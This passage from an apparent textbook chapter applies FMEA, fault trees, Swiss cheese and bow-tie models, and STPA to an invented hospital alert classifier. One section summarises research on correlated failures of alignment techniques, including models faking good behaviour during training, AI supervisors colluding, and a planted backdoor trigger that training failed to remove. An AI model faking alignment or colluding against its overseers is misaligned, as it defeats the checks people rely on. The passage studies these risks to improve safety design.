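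The scores are ordinal, so they show order but not the distances between values. A failure with an occurrence score of 4 happens more often than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as often. Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, which can reverse a ranking.

The flat battery scores 180 and the frozen readings score 144, and both have a severity of 9. Suppose an occurrence score of 4 means ten times a year and a 2 means once a year. Suppose also that staff miss one in 50 failures with a detection score of 5 and half of those with a score of 8. The hospital then has 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 unnoticed flat batteries a year and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 unnoticed freezes. The freezes are two and a half times as dangerous, yet they rank lower in the table.

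A team can avoid the worst of this by sorting the rows by severity first, so that frequent minor failures don't rank above rare fatal ones. If the hospital has logs, the team can also replace the scores with estimated rates, which it can validly multiply. The list of failure modes is useful even if the team ignores the products of the scores.

### What counts as a failure when errors are expected

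The row with the highest number, the classifier missing a patient, is also the most unusual, because it may not involve a component in a bad state. A flat battery is in a bad state, and somebody can charge it. The classifier may be in exactly the state its vendor intended when it misses a patient, since the contract allows it to miss 15 percent.

Kaestner and Vasilescu tell analysts to assume that any prediction could be wrong. They call "wrong prediction" a coarse failure mode that every model has, and say it may not break down further. The textbook chapter for the same course, also called *Planning for Mistakes*, recommends thinking of a model as an unreliable component that may err for unknown reasons at unknown times. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) also treats the model as an inherently unreliable module.

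This is a sensible working assumption because it moves attention from why the model erred to what the rest of the system does next, but it hides differences that matter to the hospital. A single missed patient, within the contract's allowance, calls for a backup such as nurses' rounds. A miss rate of 25 percent breaches the contract, and only an audit would reveal it. If the classifier meets its contract overall but misses most patients with heart pumps, the hospital needs to exclude those patients or monitor them another way. Each of these failures should have its own row, with its own method of detection.

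The requirement may also be wrong. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds fault with three definitions of a working product. "Fit for its intended use" does not help if the intended use is impossible. "Performs as the vendor claims" lets the vendor choose a claim that falls short of what the customer needs. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" is so broad that it includes every ethical complaint. The hospital's vendor could satisfy the second definition by predicting transfers to intensive care very well, even though the hospital wants to know which patients are getting worse. It therefore helps to note beside each row which requirement the component would violate.

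The causes of a wrong prediction often lie in how the developers built the model, so some engineers apply FMEA to that work. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the driverless-truck company Torc, notes that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, describes a need to analyse the training process. For this, the paper uses process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine the steps of production. With this method, "labels come from the wrong patients" becomes a failure mode of the labelling step, where somebody can correct it.

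### A fault tree for the late treatment

FMEA works forward from causes, whereas a fault tree works backward from an unwanted event. The analyst puts that event at the top and breaks it down until each branch ends in a basic event, which is one the analyst chooses not to break down further. Gates join the events. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

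The following tree covers a deteriorating patient who gets treatment too late. The percentages are invented and apply to each deteriorating patient. Suppose the classifier misses 20 percent of these patients in use, although the contract allows only 15 percent.

- Treatment comes too late (OR)
  - The response team arrives late: 3%
  - Nobody notices the patient in time (AND)
    - Nurses' rounds miss the patient: 10%
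    - No alert reaches a nurse (OR)
      - The classifier gives a low score: 20%
      - The network or the handset loses the alert: 1%

If the events below an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, so the classifier and the rounds both miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percent of patients. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from 1. No alert reaches a nurse in 1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8 percent of cases, and the rounds miss 10 percent of those, so nobody notices 2.08 percent of patients. At the top of the tree, the probability of late treatment is 1 − (0.9792 × 0.97) = 5.0 percent, or about 50 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients.

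Even without numbers, the tree shows its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of just enough basic events to cause the top event. This tree has three: the classifier and the rounds both miss the patient; the alert gets lost and the rounds miss the patient; and the response team comes late. The last set contains only one event, so there is no backup if the response team is late.

The analyst can also use these numbers to compare repairs. Halving the classifier's misses would cut late treatments from 50 to about 41 per 1,000, but halving the team's late arrivals would cut them to about 35. Improving the classifier would help less because it already has a backup.

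Kaestner and Vasilescu describe two ways to use such a tree to improve a design. The designer can remove a basic event or add another event that must also happen before harm follows. In their example, a driverless train uses a vision system to detect people in the doors. With a second protection in place, an error by the vision system alone can't trap anyone.

### Where the numbers come from

The hospital can get the 1 percent figure for lost alerts from its maintenance logs, or by sending test alerts every night and counting those that arrive. This is the most reliable figure in the tree, because the performance of networks and handsets depends little on who the patient is. The 3 percent figure for late arrivals can come from the times of calls and arrivals, though a yearly average will hide nights when many more arrivals were late.

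The 10 percent for rounds is harder to establish. Somebody has to go through old records and judge when an attentive nurse could have noticed each patient. Those records also date from before the alert, and nurses who now rely on it may look less closely.

The classifier's 20 percent figure looks the most precise of the four but may be the least dependable. To count missed patients, the hospital needs to know who was deteriorating, but its records show only who went to intensive care. The figure is also an average over types of patient, and it stops being valid when the vendor retrains the model. If the hospital uses the vendor's figure instead, it faces a problem that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find in many risk estimates. Organisations multiply several low failure probabilities, which often come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, and gain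 a false sense of control.

The weakest assumption, which has no line in the tree, is that the classifier and the rounds miss patients independently. Suppose that one deteriorating patient in five is "quiet", with vital signs that stay near normal until late. The classifier misses 60 percent of the quiet patients and 10 percent of the others, for an average of 20 percent. The rounds miss 34 percent and 4 percent, for an average of 10 percent. These averages are the same as before, but the share of patients missed by both is now 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 4.4 percent, more than twice the 2 percent in the tree. The classifier and the rounds share no component, but their misses overlap because the quiet patients are harder for both to detect.

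The hospital can check this by counting how many of the patients the classifier missed were also missed on rounds. Even so, as Kaestner and Vasilescu point out, analysts will probably leave some events out of the tree, and the total will not include them.

### Slices, holes and latent conditions

In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, the slices stand for backups like these and the holes for their weaknesses. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for health care quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One defence is a rule for marking left and right on X-ray images. Surgeons also sign the correct spot when they first meet the patient, and staff check the mark against the record in the operating room.

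Reason traced the holes to two kinds of cause. Active failures are unsafe acts by people directly involved in the work, such as a nurse silencing a handset. Latent conditions are dormant weaknesses that earlier decisions created. At the hospital, these might include the purchase of too few battery chargers, a threshold nobody has reviewed since installation, and the vendor's decision to use transfers as a proxy for deterioration.

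The distinction changes what an investigator does with an error. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, with a system approach, which looks at their working conditions and tries to build defences. An investigator may trace the silenced handset to the number of false alerts, and then to whoever set the threshold. Some accidents happen without any error at the front line. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, mentions the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, to which no unsafe act by the crews contributed.

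Learned components can carry latent conditions of their own. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health care providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill people were. Black patients had spent less for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

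### Does the model treat failure as random?

Kroll and colleagues group the Swiss cheese model with older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, and describe it as a model in which failure "is assumed to be random". If that description is right, the Swiss cheese model suits learned components badly, because their errors cluster in unusual cases.

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gives the charge some support by explaining the model in the same way, with holes that open and close at random and cause an accident when they align by chance. Perneger wanted to find out whether health care professionals understood the model alike, not to criticise it, and on the whole they did not. The 85 respondents who said they knew the model well judged an average of 15.3 of 23 statements about it correctly, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. Only 31 percent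 recognised that an active error is one of the holes. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact figures don't matter much, but people who use the model evidently mean different things by it.

Part of the trouble is that Reason kept redrawing his model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that many versions came in the ten years between his first model of organisational accidents and the Swiss cheese model. A 1997 version has a triangle beneath the slices, with paths that run from the organisation through the workplace to unsafe acts, and others that bypass the workers. The well-known picture from 2000 leaves these paths out, so anyone who knows only that picture sees no causes for the holes, and chance seems the obvious explanation for them.

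Reason's own account does not rely on chance. A latent condition comes from somebody's decision, and an investigator can look for it before an accident as well as after. Hopkins argues that major accidents happen because barriers the organisation believed it had were missing for organisational reasons, not because several reliable barriers failed at once by bad luck. On this point, Kroll and colleagues have criticised the popular picture rather than Reason's theory.

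In an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, Hopkins grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he adds that this "is not the fault of the model". This is too generous to the Swiss cheese model, because its picture shows the slices as separate and doesn't show when two of them depend on the same thing. An analyst can therefore list a latent condition for each slice without noticing that it is the same condition.

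He is more persuasive against Leveson's complaint that the Swiss cheese model is really a row of dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both models as chains of events. But one domino's fall is sufficient to knock over the next, while a hole in one slice is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. If the classifier misses a patient, that does not cause staff on their rounds to miss the patient too, and normally they won't.

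### The bow-tie diagram

Hopkins notes that the Swiss cheese model extends easily to the bow-tie diagram, which is now widely used for major accident risks. An unwanted event is the knot in the middle. Its possible causes fan out to the left, with the barriers that should prevent it, and its possible consequences fan out to the right, with the barriers that should limit the harm. The left half resembles a fault tree on its side.

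Let the knot be "A patient is deteriorating and nobody has noticed." The analyst then lists the barriers and, for each, whatever could weaken it:

| Barrier | Side of the knot | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's alert | Before | Hospital network down; patient unlike the training records |
| Nurses' rounds | Before | Too few nurses |
| Alarm at the nurses' station for extreme readings | After | Hospital network down; too few nurses |
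| Call button for patients and relatives | After | Patient confused or asleep |
| Response team | After | Hospital network down, so pagers fail; team busy with false alerts |

The last column shows what each barrier depends on, which the Swiss cheese diagram leaves out. Of the hospital's five barriers, three depend on the network and two on staffing, with one depending on both. If the network fails on a night with too few nurses, the call button is the only barrier unaffected, and it works only if the patient is awake.

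### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Engineers often use the beta-factor formula to estimate the effect of common-cause failures, in which one shared cause defeats several protections together. Let *p* be the probability that a layer fails when needed, and let *β* be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer. With *n* similar layers, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

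*P = ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp*

Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 1,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause shared by all three, the probability that all three fail together is 0.09³ + 0.01 = 0.0107, or about one time in 93. The first term covers layers that fail separately but at the same time, and the second covers the shared cause.

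| Layers | All failures independent | One tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

In the right-hand column, the fourth layer barely lowers the figure, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 1 in 100. With only three layers, halving the shared fraction to 5 percent lowers the figure to about 1 in 171. At the hospital, a separate radio link for the pagers might therefore help more than another alarm on the same network.

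For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate *β* from failure records at many similar plants. Nobody has such records for a particular set of learned components, so the hospital would have to run all its layers on the same patients and count the joint failures. If three layers failed together once in 1,000 deteriorating patients, the hospital would need about 10,000 such patients to see ten joint failures. At 20 a day, this would take 500 days, and the vendor would have retrained the classifier five times in that period.

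The formula is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats either every layer or none, and that it occurs at a steady rate. An attacker who finds an input that gets past all the layers will use it repeatedly, and the average failure rate is then of very little use to the defender.

### Models that check other models

Suppose the vendor responds to complaints about missed patients by adding a second classifier, trained on the same records, and a third model that grades the decisions of the other two. All three layers can miss the same patients, because the records label a patient who needed intensive care when no bed was free as one who was not getting worse. Both classifiers learn to give such patients low scores, and a grader trained on the same labels will mark those scores as correct.

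Kaestner and Vasilescu warn that redundant models are rarely independent. They note that guardrails, the checks developers place between a model's output and any action, used to be fixed rules and are now often another model. A language model that filters a similar model's output may have been trained on much of the same text and corrected in much the same way. An input unusual enough to make one fail has a fair chance of making the other fail too.

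*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing.

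Three of the techniques overlap almost completely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model toward what they prefer. A variant takes the ratings from another AI system. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
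- the model learns early on to fake good behaviour;
- narrow training on something like insecure code makes the model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is no easier than producing it;
- the model carries the lessons of training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The two techniques that rely on AI supervision could also fail if the systems colluded. A developer who combined all three techniques would get much less protection than they might expect from three layers.

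Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering make a better pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai's table lists five weaknesses for debate and two for representation engineering. The techniques share only one, which is that both depend on the model carrying its training over safely to new situations. The other weakness of representation engineering is the danger that the model learns early on to fake good behaviour.

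These conclusions are reasoned judgements, since Dung and Mai measured no correlations. Their text and table also disagree in places. In the text, they warn that systems built by iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, may deceive or collude, but in the table they mark the technique as having neither problem. The case that the three techniques overlap is stronger, because they clearly share a training process. It also has some experimental support from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a planted trigger for bad behaviour.

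A less accurate second layer can therefore add more protection than a more accurate one, if it misses fewer of the cases that the first layer missed. Suppose that the hospital's two classifiers each miss 20 percent of deteriorating patients, and that the second misses 70 percent of those that the first missed. Together they miss 14 percent. A fixed rule that raises an alert whenever oxygen falls below one limit and breathing rises above another might miss 40 percent of deteriorating patients, but only 45 percent of those that the first classifier missed. The first classifier and the rule would together miss 9 percent. The rule still depends on the same sensors, but not on the vendor's labels.

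Kaestner and Vasilescu describe the same design for cars. A learned controller steers, and a simple program that engineers can verify overrides it with a safe command if the car starts to leave its lane. The program doesn't need information about why the controller failed to adjust for a slippery patch of road.

### Products that plainly do not work

Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for focusing on components, through benchmarks, filters and further training, when safety depends on the whole system. They still accept that good components are necessary. The argument for checking components first is that many products on the market have failed at their basic task.

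Raji and colleagues started from a public list of over 800 AI incidents and controversies and selected 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. The faults in the following three products are clear without a theory of complex interactions. An automated system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for someone else, and it marked 97 percent of the tests as suspicious. The government then cancelled visas based on the results.

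The closest case to the hospital alert is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Outside researchers tested it and found that its risk scores were poorly calibrated for other hospitals and that it discriminated against under-represented groups. Each hospital could have tested the model on its own past patients before relying on it. In an FMEA, filling in the row for missed patients prompts this test, because whoever fills it in has to give an occurrence score and its source.

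Raji and colleagues also describe a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that owners could silence with a wave of the hand. Its maker, Nest Labs, recalled it in 2014 after finding that the sensor could register a wave by mistake. The failure mode is "sensor registers a wave that nobody made", the effect is a silent alarm during a fire, and the severity is the highest on the scale. A team that filled in that row would have had good reason to add a safeguard before selling the product.

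The 283 cases show that product failures are common enough, and crude enough, that skipping the component analysis is hard to excuse. They do not show what share of AI harms comes from broken products, because Raji and colleagues chose cases where the technology had failed and set aside those where the trouble lay in its surroundings. The cases also end in 2021, before companies began to deploy language-model agents widely.

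Even in these cases, the broken part seldom caused the harm alone. Idaho used a formula to set assistance limits for people with developmental disabilities. The formula's makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and many people's support fell sharply. An FMEA could have caught the bad data. But the officials who heard appeals believed they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results, so they left the wrong amounts in place. A component analysis would not list this as a failure, because the officials were doing their job as they understood it.

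## Analysing safety as a control problem

The Idaho officials followed their rules, but people still lost support because nobody who could correct the formula was checking its results. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), such gaps in control are the cause of accidents, whether or not any part has failed.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so when the ferries reached port, nobody could drive the rental cars away. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas ask which component of the cars failed, and there is no good answer because the device worked as designed.

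Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact. Weight is different, because an engineer can weigh the parts separately and add up the results. Adding up works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined two at a time. The hospital alert breaks at least two of these conditions, because nurses may watch patients less closely when they have the alert, and today's transfers to intensive care become labels for the next version of the classifier.

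Somebody has to limit how the parts of a system behave together. If every airline could land at Heathrow whenever it liked, many would choose five in the afternoon, and no single pilot could prevent the crowding. Air traffic control keeps the aircraft a minimum distance apart. Keeping that distance is a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard.

In STAMP, a control can work without a person or a computer. For example, old railway semaphores had a weight that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. Leveson and Thomas also count maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as controls. Under a definition this wide, an investigator can describe any accident as a loss of control, so the description alone is not evidence for the model. STAMP is useful only if it helps analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss.

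### Why Leveson rejects chains of events

In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas that by conservative estimates killed 2,000 people. Leveson writes out the accident as a chain of six events. A worker washed some pipes without inserting a safety disk, water leaked into a storage tank, the tank exploded, a relief valve opened, the gas escaped, and the wind carried it into the surrounding neighbourhood. This chain begins with the pipe washing, and the Indian government blamed the accident on how the worker had done it.

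The chain omits most of what made the plant dangerous. To save money, managers had turned off the refrigeration that was supposed to keep the chemical at or below 5 degrees Celsius. The tank was then at nearly 20 degrees, so they raised the threshold of its temperature alarm from 11 degrees to 20. Inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, but it wasn't on the maintenance sheet. The company had also cut the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Leveson concludes that if somebody had inserted the disk that night, something else would have triggered an accident.

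The pressure to cut costs weakened the refrigeration, the alarm, the supervision and the maintenance at Bhopal over several years, so it doesn't fit into the chain as an event between two others. Adding a barrier to break the chain might not have helped, because the cuts had weakened more than one of the barriers the plant already had.

A chain of events can still include such causes. An analyst could put "budget cut" into a fault tree as a common cause of several failures, but nothing in the procedure for building a fault tree prompts anyone to look for it. An analyst using STAMP starts from the constraint that water must not touch the chemical, and asks who was responsible for enforcing it and what they knew. Those questions lead directly to the maintenance sheet and the missing supervisor. No one can test Leveson's claim that something else would have triggered an accident, but a similar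 leak at the plant a year earlier supports it.

### Controllers and their process models

A controller, human or automated, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses those commands using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state.

In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches in its landing gear did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore stayed closed. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Each controller's action suited its process model, but the automation's model wrongly had the aircraft still in the air, and the pilots' model wrongly had the reversers open.

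A control structure is a diagram that joins such loops. Controllers with more authority appear higher in the diagram, so commands run down and feedback runs up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that the command will be right or that anybody will obey it.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four conditions for a controller, whether it is an AI system, a person or both together. It needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A person who shares control with an AI system also needs a model of how that system behaves. The hospital's classifier meets these conditions only partly. It observes vital signs but receives no signal about whether a nurse came, and it was trained to predict transfers rather than to protect patients.

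### Applying Leveson's lessons to AI

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and applies each to AI. The first four are that reliable components do not make a safe system, that reliable software can be unsafe, that describing accidents as chains of events leaves out too much, and that there may be better ways than probabilities to understand risk. The other three are that operators' errors come from their work environment, that systems drift toward higher risk, and that blame hinders learning.

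His example of predictive policing shows why improving a model may not be enough. Researchers have proposed many ways to make crime predictions fairer. But if officers already use their discretion to over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will still make more arrests there, whatever the model's fairness score. Those arrests may then become training data. A safety constraint for this system has to cover what the officers do as well as what the model predicts.

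Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automation was not designed to identify such a truck, and that the car allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests that the design must prevent this inattention. The vision system must also either detect predictable obstacles such as crossing trucks or operate only where its errors can't create a hazard. An engineer can act on these constraints without first deciding what average accuracy is good enough.

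The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a harder case for the control view. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe attributes the harm to the lack of a process model, because nobody had represented what a false accusation would do to a family. This explains part of the harm, but a control analysis helps only if the authority wants to protect the people it has power over, and Dobbe writes that the policy dehumanised the families. He accepts that any such method can entrench existing power, and he wants vulnerable people to help design the controls.

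Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design", which seems to contradict his own first lesson, that safety belongs to the whole system. By that lesson, a language model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check has different hazards from one that can issue refunds. His underlying complaint that developers struggle to state safety requirements for such models is still fair.

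### Losses, hazards and constraints for the hospital alert

STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis, applies STAMP in four steps. The analyst defines losses, hazards and constraints, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then writes loss scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. As before, the hospital's details and numbers are invented.

The hospital and the vendor have already agreed on losses L-1 to L-3 and hazards H-1 to H-4. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint:

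- SC-1: A deteriorating patient must receive treatment within the time that the illness allows (H-1).
- SC-2: Staff must not treat a patient for a deterioration that the patient does not have (H-2).
- SC-3: The response team must be free for patients who need it (H-3).
- SC-4: Patient records must stay where outsiders cannot read them (H-4).

Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for a hazard that occurs anyway, so the analyst adds one more:

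- SC-5: If a deteriorating patient has gone too long without treatment, staff must find out and limit the harm (H-1).

None of the constraints mentions a classifier, because naming a solution this early could rule out a better one.

SC-1 and SC-3 conflict, because more alerts help staff to find deteriorating patients but also keep the response team busy. Leveson gives the example of train doors, which must stay closed unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. Designers have to decide how to resolve such conflicts, or whoever sets the alert threshold will do so unintentionally.

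### The control structure

The hospital's rules require a nurse to examine the patient after every alert, so the analyst treats the alert as a command. The table lists the controllers and the channels between them.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Nurses, response team, alert settings | Set staffing, the threshold and the rules for answering alerts | Monthly totals of alerts, calls and transfers |
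| Vendor | Alert software | Install a new version | Counts of alerts and missed cases |
| Alert software, including the classifier | Nurse | Send an alert | Vital signs; a nurse's dismissal of an alert |
| Nurse | Alerts, response team | Dismiss an alert, silence the handset, call the team | Alerts; the patient's condition |
| Response team | Patient's treatment | Start, continue or stop treatment | The patient's condition |

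To find missing feedback, the analyst asks what information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities. A nurse who calls the response team needs to know whether it is free, but no channel in the table provides that information. Managers receive monthly totals, so they can't tell that tonight's staffing is too low for the number of alerts. The software receives data on whether a nurse has dismissed an alert, but not on whether she examined the patient first.

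### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard when it is given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks every command for each of these possibilities. For each unsafe control action, the analyst must state the context that makes the command unsafe, because a command that was always unsafe would not be in the design. The context must describe the real state of the system. A controller's error about that state is a cause, which the analyst examines later.

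| | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Withheld | Software sends no alert while a patient is deteriorating and no nurse has noticed | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Given | Software sends an alert about a stable patient while the nurse is attending to a deteriorating one | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Too late | Software sends an alert when too little time remains for treatment | H-1 |
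| UCA-4 | Withheld | Nurse does not call the response team for a deteriorating patient | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Given | Nurse calls the team for a stable patient while another patient needs it | H-2, H-3 |
| UCA-6 | Wrong order | Nurse dismisses an alert before examining a deteriorating patient | H-1 |
| UCA-7 | Kept up too long | Nurse leaves the handset silenced after a procedure ends, while a patient is deteriorating | H-1 |
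| UCA-8 | Stopped too soon | Response team stops treatment before the patient is stable | H-1 |
| UCA-9 | Given | Managers raise the alert threshold while the ward has too few nurses for its rounds | H-1 |
| UCA-10 | Given | Managers demand an answer to every alert within five minutes while the ward is short of nurses | Not yet listed |

UCA-9 makes the software miss more patients when the nurses' rounds are also missing more, so both protections are weak at the same time. Under UCA-10, nurses who run to every alert will be late with medicines and dressings for everybody else, and none of the four hazards covers this. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the analyst adds H-5: A patient goes without care that staff had already planned (L-1).

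The analyst leaves an unsafe control action in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work. The analyst then turns each entry into a constraint on its controller. For UCA-1, the constraint is that the software must send an alert whenever a patient is deteriorating and no nurse has noticed. Leveson and Thomas write similar constraints for an aircraft's automatic brakes, which engineers can program to obey them. The vendor can't do this with a classifier whose contract allows it to miss 15 percent of deteriorating patients. The constraint is still useful, because it shows that some other part of the hospital has to find the patients the classifier misses.

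### From two unsafe control actions to requirements

For each unsafe control action, the analyst works backward to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its rules for choosing commands may be wrong, or its process model may not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analyst also has to explain what was wrong with the feedback.

The FMEA already covered some causes of UCA-1, such as frozen readings, but it did not include the following scenario. To spare the nurses repeated alerts, the software blocks further alerts about a patient for 60 minutes after a nurse dismisses one. At 2:00 a nurse answers an alert, examines the patient, correctly finds nothing wrong and dismisses the alert. At 2:05 the patient starts to deteriorate. The classifier's score rises past the threshold, but the software sends no alert until 3:00. On a quiet day, the nurse and the response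 team need another 30 minutes, so treatment starts at 3:30, 85 minutes after the deterioration began and 25 minutes past the 60-minute limit for this illness.

Every part met its specification, and the nurse made no mistake. The fault is in the blocking rule's process model, which assumes from one examination that the patient will be well for an hour. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar flaw in an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and not apply the brakes while it is still rolling down the runway.

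In the worst case, the patient starts to deteriorate just after the dismissal, so the block can safely last no longer than:

*longest safe block = time until harm − time from alert to treatment*

On a quiet day, this is 60 − 30 = 30 minutes. On the bad night described earlier, the nurse and the team need 75 minutes, so the result is negative and even a very short block is unsafe. The analyst therefore writes one requirement for the software and another for the managers:

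- R-1: The software must send a new alert if a patient's readings worsen after a dismissal, however recent the dismissal.
- R-2: Managers must staff the ward so that treatment can start within 60 minutes of an alert, or move patients to a ward that can manage this.

R-1 will produce more false alerts, which brings back the conflict between SC-1 and SC-3.

UCA-5 concerns the response team that all the wards share. A nurse on one ward receives an alert about a patient who is breathing fast after physiotherapy. The rules say to call the team when in doubt, so she does. Two minutes later, a nurse on another ward calls about a patient in real danger, but the team is already busy. The first nurse followed the rules. In her process model, the team was free and nobody else needed it, and she had no means of finding out otherwise. This leads to two more requirements:

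- R-3: Nurses must be able to see whether the team is free and who else is waiting for it.
- R-4: One named person on each shift must see all open calls and have the authority to redirect the team.

R-3 could introduce a new cause of UCA-4, because a nurse who sees that the team is busy may put off a call she should make. The analyst therefore has to check each requirement against the table before the hospital adopts it.

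A correct command may also fail to be carried out. The software may send an alert to a handset with a flat battery, or the team may set off and get stuck in a lift. To include security, the analyst also considers how an attacker could forge, block or read each message. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "battery flat", without describing the scenario in which they occur. Such a list is little more than an FMEA, and it wouldn't have shown how a correct dismissal and a well-meant blocking rule can combine to delay treatment.

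### The classifier as controller, sensor or adviser

The analysis so far treats the alert as a command. The hospital could use the same score in other ways, and the analyst would then find different problems.

| Role | Use on the ward | How a missed patient appears in the analysis | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Software reserves a bed and calls the response team by itself | Unsafe control action by the software | A separate fixed rule must call the team for extreme readings |
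| Sensor | Score appears on a screen beside pulse and blood pressure | Misleading feedback to the nurse | Screen must distinguish a low score from a missing one |
| Adviser | Handset recommends a call, and the nurse accepts or rejects it | Bad advice, together with a nurse's reason for accepting it | Nurse must know for which patients the advice is unreliable |

The software also needs feedback about free beds and the team's other calls when it acts as a controller, but not in its other roles. When it acts as an adviser, it can mislead a nurse by giving no recommendation, because the nurse may take that to mean the patient is well.

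Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about what controls what usually have little effect on the results, because a missing command that the analyst has labelled as feedback will be found later as missing feedback. This is true of the missed patient, who appears in every row. But the role assigned to the classifier also determines who has to fix the problem. If it is a controller, the vendor has to limit what it can do. The vendor therefore has an interest in calling it a sensor, because the duty to notice the patient then falls on the nurse and the vendor can say that it only supplied information.

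The analyst should look at what happens on the ward rather than at the manual. If nurses call the team after nearly every recommendation without examining the patient, the classifier is in practice a controller.

### Using STPA on social and ethical harms

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs and to face recognition in police investigations. Both systems can harm people without a physical accident. By the paper's informal count, 27 of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) use a machine-learned score of this kind.

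For the drug score, they merged an initial list of more than thirty losses into five groups: death, injury or disability; unequal treatment; social and economic injury; worse health care; and pressure toward crime or unsafe treatment. The hazards include a doctor abandoning a patient or prescribing too much. If the system provides no score, the value defaults to zero, which is dangerous for a patient prone to addiction. If the score is too high, the patient may be left in pain or give up on the medical system.

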